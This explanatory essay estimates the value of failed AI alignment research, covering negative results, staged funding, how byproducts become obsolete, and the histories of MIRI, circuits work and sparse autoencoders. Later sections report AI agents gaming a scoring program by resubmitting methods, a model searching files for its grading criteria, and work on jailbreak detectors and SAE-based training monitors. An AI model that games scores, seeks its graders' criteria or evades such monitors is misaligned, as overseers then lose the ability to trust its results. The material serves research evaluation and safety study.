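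The figures for the similar approach assume that it has a 60% chance of being sound if the original is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Proving the original unsound therefore lowers belief in the similar approach only slightly further than an experiment does, because even certainty that the original is unsound would leave it at 30%. The reason for the failure can matter more than the strength of the evidence. If both approaches assume that researchers can read a model's goals from its internal activity, and the experiment shows that they can't, belief in the similar approach should fall almost as far as belief in the original. If the original failed because of a detail that only it used, belief in the similar approach should barely change.

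### Adding the negative result to the running example

In the running example, somebody acts on a documented negative result with probability 0.4. The result is right 80% of the time, as in the table's well-powered experiment, and moving the money then gains 1.5 points. It is wrong 20% of the time, and abandoning the sound approach then loses 1.0 point. The expected value of reaching this rung is:

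0.4 × (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.0) = 0.4 points

The project has a 20% chance of ending with this outcome, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points and raises the project's total from 3.4 to 3.48.

This lowers the price only slightly, from $2.94 million to $2.87 million per point. Even if somebody always acted on the result, the rung would contribute only 0.2 points. The value would be much larger if more money depended on the answer. With ten times as much money at stake, and gains and losses ten times as large, the rung would contribute 0.8 points. An evaluator who gives a negative result a high value should therefore be able to say who is about to spend a lot on the approach.

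The 0.4 and the 80% are invented, but *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*, from Rethink Priorities, uses similar inputs. In one example, a report has a 90% chance of justifying a change and the funder has a 30% chance of making it, so the chance of any effect is 27%. The model also assumes that a funder who changes moves in the right direction 99% of the time. That would be too confident for alignment, where nobody can measure afterwards how much risk the money removed.

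The 0.4 points apply only to projects that end on this rung, so the evaluator shouldn't add them to a higher one.

### When nobody uses the result

Researchers may never publish the failure. Kasy (2021) reviews evidence that published research in many fields is highly selected, meaning that whether a result is published depends partly on what the result is. An unpublished failure belongs on the "nothing usable" rung, so an evaluator who expects the team not to publish one should lower the 20%. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) favour pre-results review, in which a journal judges a study before anyone knows the results. A funder could do something similar by paying for the write-up in advance, whatever the result.

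Publishing a negative result isn't enough if people don't believe it or carry on regardless. According to the American Economic Association, researchers cite findings that failed to replicate as often as findings that replicated. Some of those citations may be criticisms, but the pattern isn't evidence that a failed replication makes people drop an idea.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that safety research might end with a strong recommendation against trying to give an AI the full range of human values, because the attempt could backfire or because something else was clearly better. He was commenting on *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021), a forum post about risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The poster, Michael St Jules, doubted that a strong and justified consensus would form when it mattered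 most. He also worried that research on how AI systems learn values could help people make the risky attempt even if the researchers advised against it. Byrnes replied that otherwise nobody would discover the better idea at all. His reply is a good reason to think the research has some value, but St Jules's doubt is a reason to keep the probability that people follow the recommendation well below 1. If the research also makes the attempt easier, the evaluator has to subtract that harm.

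A funder who believes the result still needs money to move before acting on it. If no funder planned to support the approach, or every dollar is already committed, learning that it doesn't work is worth close to zero. Switching can also bring expenses, such as final grants to old recipients and finding new ones. The Rethink Priorities model leaves these out, which its documentation lists as a limitation. In the running example, switching costs equivalent to 1.0 point would cancel the whole expected gain.

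Another group might soon have made the same discovery anyway. Suppose the 1.5 and 1.0 points cover three years of spending, and another group would have settled the question after one year. The project's result then affects only the first year of spending, and the rung's contribution drops from 0.08 points to about 0.03. The Rethink Priorities model accounts for this by multiplying the annual benefit by the number of years for which the research deserves credit. Some of its examples use a single year, and according to its documentation, even a funder's own account of what it would have done may be unreliable.

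### Funding research in stages

A negative result can inform decisions made after a project, but a funder who pays in stages can also use bad news to stop the project itself. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin studied this for a proposed US programme to make liquid fuel from coal. They argued that the government should ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify further investigation, rather than whether to build a whole industry at once.

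An example with invented figures illustrates the reasoning of Weitzman and colleagues. A project's first stage costs $2 million, its second costs $8 million, and its benefits average $8 million. A funder who must commit to both stages expects to lose $2 million. Now suppose the funder learns from the first stage whether the benefits will average $18 million or −$2 million, which are equally likely. The funder can then continue only if the figure is $18 million, so the expected result is −2 + 0.5 × (18 − 8), a gain of $3 million. Half the time the funder pays $2 million and receives no benefits. Weitzman and colleagues warn against treating this money as wasted, because the project is worth starting only if the funder can stop after the first stage.

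They considered a $10 billion programme to develop fuel from coal, leading to an industry that produced a million barrels a day. Under their assumptions, the government should continue the programme as long as the fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than imported oil, even though nobody would want to build the industry at that price without first learning more. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review, so a research funder might not need to check on a team every month.

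The general rule comes from Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. They assume that benefits arrive only at the end, that their uncertain size follows a normal distribution, and that this uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If *C* is the expected cost of finishing, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefits, the funder should continue when:

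*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ], where *Y* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases where *Y* is at least μ. For a project with $10 million left to spend and a σ of $20 million, the cutoff for μ is about −$10 million. Funding can therefore make sense even when the average benefit is below zero, because the funder can stop before having to accept a negative benefit. But paying in stages helps only if the uncertainty about whether an alignment method works shrinks before the project ends.

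Suppose the running example had a $2 million first stage that identified every project that would end on the "documented negative result" rung. The funder would save the other $8 million in 20% of cases, so the expected cost would fall from $10 million to $8.4 million, and the price to about $2.4 million per point. If the test also wrongly stopped a tenth of the other projects, the price would be about $2.5 million per point, still lower than without the test. The evaluator can count either the $8 million saved or what that money achieves elsewhere, but not both. The running example has no such test, so its cost stays at $10 million.

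A funder with several approaches must also decide which to try first. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives an example with two technologies for the same job, only one of which anyone would use. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the funder should try omega first, because it can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and try alpha if omega fails. That order is worth 56.3 in total, compared with 55.9 for the other order.

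Weitzman's rule gives each option a "reservation price", which depends only on that option. For a project that costs *c* and has a probability *p* of a reward *R*, and otherwise yields nothing, the price without discounting is *R* − *c*/*p*. The funder tries the option with the highest price first and stops once the best reward found exceeds the price of every untried option. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the funder first tries the one that is less likely to succeed.

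This is an argument for testing moonshots early, but the advantage in the example is less than 1%, and the model leaves out much of what matters in alignment. It assumes that one option's failure reveals nothing about the others. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best testing order under many forms of learning during the search. Weitzman also assumes that nobody can use an untested option. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops this assumption and shows that the best order can change. An AI developer could well adopt an untested safety method, in which case a negative result is valuable because it shows that the method is worse than the developer thought.

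Weitzman's model also has no deadline. If the funder in his example had only two periods, trying omega first would leave no time for alpha. The funder should then start with alpha, which is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega.

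## How byproducts lose value when AI methods change

Obsolescence is the loss of a byproduct's usefulness as AI methods change or better substitutes appear. The running example's total of 3.48 points includes 0.40 for projects that took the wrong approach but failed with time remaining. Suppose the 2.5 points used to calculate that 0.40 cover ten years of use and assume that every byproduct stays equally useful throughout. Constant usefulness is unlikely because AI methods change quickly.

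### Wear, sudden change and replacement

Some byproducts lose value gradually. A test for dangerous behaviour becomes less informative to developers each year as new models learn to pass it, and software stops running when nobody maintains it. This gradual loss mainly affects tools, because concepts need no maintenance and researchers who stay in the field keep learning.

A sudden change in the dominant kind of AI system can make a byproduct useless. Code that reads the internal activity of one architecture may not work on the next, and alignment agendas written for agents with explicit utility functions had the same problem when language models became dominant. General concepts tend to stay useful longer. Corrigibility, for example, came out of work on utility functions, but people can still ask whether a language model accepts correction. Researchers can usually retrain, although someone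 whose only skill is tuning one type of system may need a year to do so.

A byproduct that still works can also lose its value if others can get the same thing more cheaply. This risk applies to anything others can rebuild from a description, including most software, many datasets and routine training methods. It would also apply to researchers if AI systems could do their work.

### A constant loss rate

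The simplest model of wear assumes that a byproduct loses usefulness at a constant yearly rate *h*, so that a fraction e^(−*ht*) is left after *t* years. Averaging this over *T* years gives the share of the original value that the byproduct keeps:

share kept = (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)

If *h* is 0.25 and *T* is 10, the share is (1 − 0.082) / 2.5, or about 0.37, so the byproducts are worth about 0.92 points instead of 2.5. (Because the loss is continuous, an *h* of 0.25 means losing 22% of the remaining value each year.) This case has a probability of 16%, so its contribution falls from 0.40 to 0.15, and the project's total falls from 3.48 to 3.23. The loss rate is invented, like the example's other figures.

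A longer period of use would add little. At this rate, a byproduct can provide at most four years' worth of its original usefulness (1/*h*), and it provides 3.7 years' worth in the first ten years.

The same formula works for sudden change if *h* is the yearly chance of a change that makes the byproduct worthless. If a fraction *r* of its value would survive the change, the share kept is *r* plus (1 − *r*) times the formula's result. With a 10% chance of such a change each year for ten years, code that would become useless keeps 63% of its value on average. A researcher who would still be 80% as useful after the change keeps 93% on average. These averages don't show that sudden change, unlike wear, could eliminate the value of all five of a funder's projects in one year if they are tied to the same architecture.

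### Discounting the same loss twice

The evaluator should apply the formula only to the "time remains" case. The 0.08 for the "out of time" case already reflects how little time developers would have to use the byproducts, so multiplying it by 0.37 as well would wrongly reduce the project's total to 3.18. The 0.02 for projects overtaken by another team's solution also stays the same, since it comes from help that researchers give soon afterwards. The values for full success and a limited method are totals for a whole outcome and should already reflect how long the method stays useful.

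The loss rate can cause the same double counting inside the "time remains" case. It shouldn't include the chance that advanced AI arrives, because this case covers only projects that failed with time left. It also shouldn't include the chance that another group builds an equivalent tool if the evaluator has already subtracted what would have happened anyway. And if the 2.5 points came from records of similar tools' lifetime use, they already reflect the loss in value, so the evaluator shouldn't discount them again.

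### Measured depreciation of research

Economists call this loss depreciation when they estimate its rate for commercial research. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, reports that most earlier work assumed a constant rate, usually 15% a year, although the true rate varies and responds to competition. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, fitted a model of companies' profits to US government data from 1987 to 2007 and found that rates in major high-tech industries were generally above 15% and differed between industries.

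Other work finds much slower losses. In *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations*, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018) estimated a loss of 2–7% a year from survey data on the revenue that Australian inventions earned, whereas earlier studies had inferred depreciation indirectly. An earlier version, *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, gave 1–5% overall but 8–9% in the first two years. If a tool's losses also slow after two years, an evaluator who extrapolates from those years will discount it too heavily. At a constant 8.5% annual loss, a byproduct keeps 41% of its value after ten years, but if the rate drops to 3% after two years, it keeps 66%.

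The economists Caballero and Jaffe found that technological knowledge became obsolete for later inventors at about 3% a year early in the twentieth century and about 12% a year in 1990.

| Loss rate (*h*) | Where a rate like this comes from | Share kept over ten years | Project total (illustrative) | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Revenue from Australian inventions (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe) | 79% | 3.39 | $2.95 million |
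| 0.12 | Technological knowledge in 1990 (Caballero and Jaffe) | 58% | 3.31 | $3.02 million |
| 0.15 | The usual assumption for business research (Hall) | 52% | 3.29 | $3.04 million |
| 0.25 | The running example | 37% | 3.23 | $3.10 million |
| 0.50 | A tool that loses half its usefulness in 17 months | 20% | 3.16 | $3.17 million |

A funder with a limit of $3 million per point would support the project only if the loss rate were below about 0.10. Only the Australian figures meet that condition.

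None of these rates carries over directly to alignment. The studies of business research and Australian inventions measure lost income, and a company can lose income because rivals have copied its invention. If every AI developer copied a safety test, its owner might earn nothing from it just as it was doing the most good. Commercial rates could therefore exaggerate the loss of value. They could also understate it, because most inventions probably face slower change than AI tools do. Caballero and Jaffe's measure is closer to what a funder of alignment research needs, because it measures how useful old knowledge is to other people, but the 1990 figure is old.

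They also found that knowledge took between one and two years to spread, on average. Under the formula, a byproduct is most useful on the day of its release, which is wrong for a tool that few people have heard of yet.

### How fast AI tools fall out of use

More recent evidence comes from *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), which followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. It counted a model as used only if the model helped to produce a paper's results. Use typically rose and then declined, peaking 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 but only 1.5 years after release for models from 2023. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter for each later year of release.

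The 23% is how much shorter each generation's life is than the last one's, not a yearly loss rate. If a tool tied to one year's models lasts four years, a tool tied to models released four years later would last about 1.4 years on the same trend. A funder supporting a multi-year project should therefore expect its tools to become obsolete sooner than similar tools do today.

The figures for the newest models are the least certain. Models from 2023 have only three yearly counts before the data end in 2025, just enough to draw a curve. Trišović also leaves out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent lifespans look too short. But the trend weakened only modestly when she limited the analysis to models with longer records.

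She describes specialising in a single model as "a depreciating investment". Among models released before 2022, the ten that kept the largest share of their peak use were all general base models, not adapted to a particular task. This fits the idea that general byproducts outlast specialised ones, although it concerns models and not the tools built for them.

An unchanged tool can stop working when a company withdraws the model it depends on. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares the publication dates of biomedical papers with the retirement dates of the models they used, and treats models that anyone can download as having no retirement date. Downloadable models let scientists repeat old experiments, but they are less useful for alignment, because a safety tool that works only on an old model doesn't reduce the risks from new ones.

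Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied judges, which are language models trained to decide which of two answers is better. Developers use judges to evaluate and train other models, and alignment researchers use them too. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy dropped for every judge and training method they tried. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy, so part of the drop came from outdated training, though the newer answers may also have been harder to judge. The trained judge lost value, but the questions, verified solutions and training method could still be used to train a new one.

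Citation patterns are weaker evidence. Most papers in a fast-growing field are new, so citations would become more recent even if old papers stayed useful. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, cite work that is 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on the older subject of evaluation metrics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded AI papers cited increasingly recent work between 2018 and 2022.

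*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, also warns against judging whether evidence is still reliable by its age alone. The newest model in a typical record was about nine months old when the record appeared, but a 500-day-old study can still be reliable about what it measured, and a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead. There is even less evidence on how long concepts last. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) speculates that papers that gain citations slowly and steadily are often theoretical or foundational.

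With evidence this thin, an evaluator might do better to give each kind of byproduct its own loss rate than to search for one correct rate. If the 2.5 points are divided in the same proportions as in the corrected estimate, tools are worth about 0.5 points, concepts 0.6 and researchers 1.4. With loss rates of 0.5 for tools, 0.05 for concepts and 0.15 for researchers, the byproducts would keep about half their combined value, and the project's total would be 3.29. The single rate of 0.25 therefore slightly undervalues a project whose main byproduct is researchers.

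### When AI systems can rebuild the tool

Automated research could replace some byproducts much faster than any of these rates suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen.

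For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers.

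Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. But there are similar results. Anthropic reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released a free agent that reduces safety failures with little human help.

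If a moonshot's main byproduct is a new way to train a model not to flatter its users, AI agents may soon be able to find an equally good method within days. The byproduct is then worth only what it achieves before they can do so. In the running example, byproducts provide 0.25 points a year before any loss of value. If AI systems could rebuild everything after one year, the evaluator would set *T* to one year and subtract only the loss of value during that year. The byproducts would then be worth 0.22 points instead of the original 2.5, and the project total would be about 3.1. Raising *h* to account for replacement as well would count the same loss twice.

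The time gained is usually longer than the time until AI systems can do the work, because someone also has to ask for the tool, check it and persuade developers to use it. Chen and colleagues' agents also succeeded only on faults that people already knew how to measure. Without a test for a fault, the agents would have had no score to improve. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

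The agents also relied on earlier human research. In single runs on flattery, they closed 29% of the gap when they began with a review of published methods and 21% when they didn't. Of the methods they proposed for flattery, 98% used an approach built on a 2023 paper. When they had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Automation may therefore reduce the value of an additional training method while increasing the value of the tests and ideas that agents start from.

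Giving an agent one researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference on average. But the agents that weren't given an idea read the same published literature, so the result is not evidence that published concepts are worthless.

### Early tools as a condition for safe automation

The main objection to treating early tools as worthless is that they may make automated research safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers automation an especially important way to use AI for safety, but thinks it could fail in many ways. He expects experimental work to be easier to automate than conceptual work because people can check experimental results more easily.

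*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and AI systems could make systematic errors in them that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still stop.

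A tool that catches such errors has to exist when developers hand over the research. Suppose one reduces the chance of a fatal undetected error by 0.03 percentage points, which makes it worth 3 points, and AI systems could have rebuilt it a month later. Spreading its value evenly over ten years would give only 0.025 points for the month gained. But if the handover happened during that month, the tool is worth the full 3 points. A replacement written by the system under test might not help, since it could contain the same errors as the research it is meant to check.

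Chen and colleagues' checks for cheating are a small example of a byproduct that could lose value as AI agents change. The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did the research, also confirmed these cases. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

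A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* worried that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Revenue and other objective measures show whether a system has become more capable, but judging whether it is aligned depends on fallible people. If alignment research is harder to automate, AI systems will replace early alignment tools more slowly than general AI progress suggests, and those tools will keep their value for longer.

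This argument applies to only a few byproducts. A tool for checking automated research has to keep working when it is moved to systems more capable than any its makers could test, and the judges that Singh and colleagues studied got worse under that kind of change. An evaluator who exempts a tool from the discount should explain which error the tool would catch and why it would still catch that error in a stronger system. The running example has no such tool, so its total stays at 3.23.

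### The running total

| Stage of the estimate (illustrative figures) | Total in points | Price per point |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 5.0 | $2.0 million |
| After removing double counting | 3.9 | $2.6 million |
| After dividing failure into several outcomes | 3.9 | $2.6 million |
| After valuing byproducts according to why the project failed | 3.4 | $2.9 million |
| After adding the negative result | 3.48 | $2.9 million |
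| After allowing for obsolescence | 3.23 | $3.1 million |

The largest correction removed 1.1 points of double counting. In the final estimate, 2.0 points come from full success, 0.9 from a limited method, 0.25 from reusable byproducts and 0.08 from the negative result. The total is most sensitive to the 5% chance of full success and the 40 points it would be worth. Halving either one removes about 1.0 point, while halving the chance or value of a limited method removes 0.45. On the threshold view, partial progress is worth little, and the total would still fall to about 2.2.

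The loss rate matters much less. Setting it to zero would raise the total from 3.23 points to 3.48, and even if the byproducts in the "time remains" case became worthless at once, the total would fall by only 0.15 points. But the funder with a limit of $3 million per point would fund the project at 3.48 points and not at 3.23.

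## What past alignment agendas left behind

In the running example, the project has a 40% chance of failing but leaving tools, concepts or researchers that others can use. That figure is invented, and the obvious place to look for a better one is the history of alignment research. Three agendas have a public record long enough to follow: a largely secret programme at MIRI, the study of "circuits" in image-recognition networks, and sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into readable features. Their histories show what people used afterwards, but how much any of them added is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

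### MIRI's unpublished research

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers step by step until the system performs well. Because nobody designs the resulting system in detail, it is hard to understand and align. In 2017 MIRI set out to find practical foundations for AI that didn't depend on this method. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes work on new foundations for optimisation, forms of cognition that are transparent to people, and a few specific alignment problems.

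Outsiders know little else about what the researchers tried. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI made much of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018 because it feared misuse.

In December 2020 MIRI published a statement by Nate Soares, then its executive director, that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, and thought it was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the team had executed the project badly, the domain was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Those explanations imply different values for the byproducts.

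After the failure, some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to different experiments. It is less clear that the failure shifted funding. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, though these figures cover the whole organisation. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and held no winter fundraiser, choosing to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

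An outside funder learned from MIRI's announcement only that a team had stopped. In the earlier example, that kind of news lowered confidence in the approach from 67% to 64%. The announcement also wouldn't count as a documented negative result on the outcome ladder, because it doesn't explain which approach failed and why. The largest loss is probably that another group could spend years repeating the same work without knowing it.

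MIRI did publish other research in 2020, including work on Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI ran several programmes in parallel and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the rest, so both frameworks belong in a different project's estimate unless someone can show that the failed project's secret research contributed to them.

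Crediting an agenda with producing researchers requires the same care. In 2019 MIRI reported that its workshops had led to a good number of hires at MIRI and at other AI safety organisations. The workshops introduced outsiders to the field, so they could have led to those hires even if MIRI had not been looking for new foundations for AI. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, worked at MIRI in 2020, when he published a survey of 11 proposals for building safe AI with methods close to existing ones and mentored two newcomers. His later career is evidence that MIRI was a useful place to work, but his public research was on the kind of system the secret project was trying to avoid.

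MIRI's strategy then changed again. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's newsletter described public communication and policy as the new top priority, although some technical research continued. The failed project may have contributed to this pessimism, but in 2020 MIRI was already just as doubtful about everyone else's proposals.

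MIRI's earlier paper on corrigibility, from 2014, also missed its goal, but MIRI published the problem and the failed attempts, and the concept is still in use. Publication is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference from MIRI's later work, since MIRI may also have had more worth publishing in 2014, but outsiders can't build on work they never see.

### Circuits in image-recognition networks

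In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues introduced a way to study neural networks by tracing how their parts work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of such research, defines a circuit as a part of a network made up of features and the weights that connect them. For example, several features that respond to lines at different angles may feed into one that responds to a curve.

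Olah and colleagues mapped the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Such a map would be of little use for understanding other systems if every network had its own circuits, so they hoped for universality, meaning that different networks would develop the same features and circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that the work on image networks found some support for this. At least some families of neurons appeared in networks with different architectures, and the same circuits seemed to produce them.

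When language models became the most capable AI systems, researchers who wanted to make such systems safe began studying them instead. No experiment had refuted the agenda. Language models have a different architecture, the transformer, in which "attention heads" move information between words. Their neurons were also harder to match across models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models that started from different random settings. One possible reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

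Researchers kept using the concept of a circuit after the change. Olsson and colleagues used it to explain how language models continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later another "Mrs", the model is likely to predict "Dalloway". The main mechanism is a circuit of two attention heads, one of which is called an induction head. This circuit appears in many transformer models.

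Olah was also an author of that paper, so it shows a researcher applying his own ideas to the next kind of system. Wang and Hanna, who had not worked on the InceptionV1 articles, led groups that used the same ideas to find circuits in GPT-2, one for working out which person in a sentence receives something and one for comparing numbers. *Towards Universality* (2024) then found a mechanism similar to the induction circuit, with slight differences, in Mamba, a language model architecture with no attention heads. By then, researchers had carried the concept of a circuit through two changes of architecture.

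Researchers have also returned to images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors in three transformer networks, much as in the original example. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits for each type of object from CLIP, a network trained on images and text. It then merged circuits for pairs of object types to test whether the merged circuits could tell the two types apart. The merged circuits overlapped strongly with circuits extracted directly for that task.

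The InceptionV1 map fared worse because it describes only one network, and nobody can use its list of neurons to inspect a language model. This fits the earlier suggestion that general concepts outlast specialised tools, although the evidence for universality is still mixed. The 2024 review of transformer research reached no firm conclusion about how far features recur between models.

The InceptionV1 work's contribution is uncertain because language researchers were already moving in a similar direction. Olsson and colleagues note that many of these researchers already took for granted that certain attention heads form in most transformers. Without the InceptionV1 work, researchers might have found induction heads later or described them differently.

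### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. When a language model processes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An SAE is trained to reconstruct each list as a sum of as few features as possible from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each feature and try to name it. The most ambitious hope was that the features would be the concepts the model really uses, so that people could list every concept it was using.

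Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models, and made SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had learned little from measuring this accuracy, because nobody knew what a smaller error would let people do.

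In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team reported a more practical test, detecting harmful user requests. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. It expected a detector based on a few readable features to ignore coincidences in the training data and therefore work better on new jailbreaks. But the linear probe did better, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The score is the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a detector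 with about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new data. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues gave a linear probe the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, the probe's score on the new data fell by 0.048. But they couldn't tell whether better SAEs would succeed, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

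The project did succeed in using SAE features to find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks. The team corrected the data before comparing the SAEs with the linear probe. This helped the probe too, so the comparison understated how useful the SAEs had been. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

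Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. The combination of these and other negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, persuaded them. No single paper should therefore get full credit for the decision. The two papers were also not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

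This is the clearest of the three cases in which a negative result redirected people. The team reduced its fundamental SAE research and turned to comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. By December 2025 it had also given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and was trying to solve particular safety problems instead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on this pragmatic kind of interpretability. Not all of them came to it because of the SAE results, since some never worked on SAEs and others had different reasons to move. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says that interpretability as a whole has hundreds of researchers, up from a handful five years earlier, and that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious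 vision probably dead.

### Replies from people who kept using SAEs

Several people objected that the test was unfair. One commenter on the DeepMind report argued that a linear probe is nearly the ideal tool when researchers already know the concept they want and have clean examples of it. SAEs are meant to find concepts nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues that the negative results come from tasks that start with known concepts.

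Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds. He had never expected one. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. His example was a biography classifier that had learned to rely on gender. His group used SAE features to remove that reliance without any data labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting certain words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought.

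DeepMind accepted part of this. It still regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offered outsiders a larger collection of them, covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. The training method penalized features that are active too often. Smith and colleagues had tested a similar penalty in their report on negative results and published it in case others found it useful.

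Outsiders do use these collections. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) runs six standard evaluations on a Gemma Scope SAE, five times each, to see whether the scores are stable. This counts as reuse, but the research is about SAEs themselves, so it reduces risk only if somebody eventually uses SAEs to make a model safer. Two other projects are closer to that kind of use. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features to compare models in an audit, and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses them to check image generators for concepts that developers tried to remove.

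The best evidence that SAEs are useful in practice comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 language model. Anthropic selected SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tests, and periodically checked training records for unusually high activity in those features. Claude sorted the flagged records, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade it. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way.

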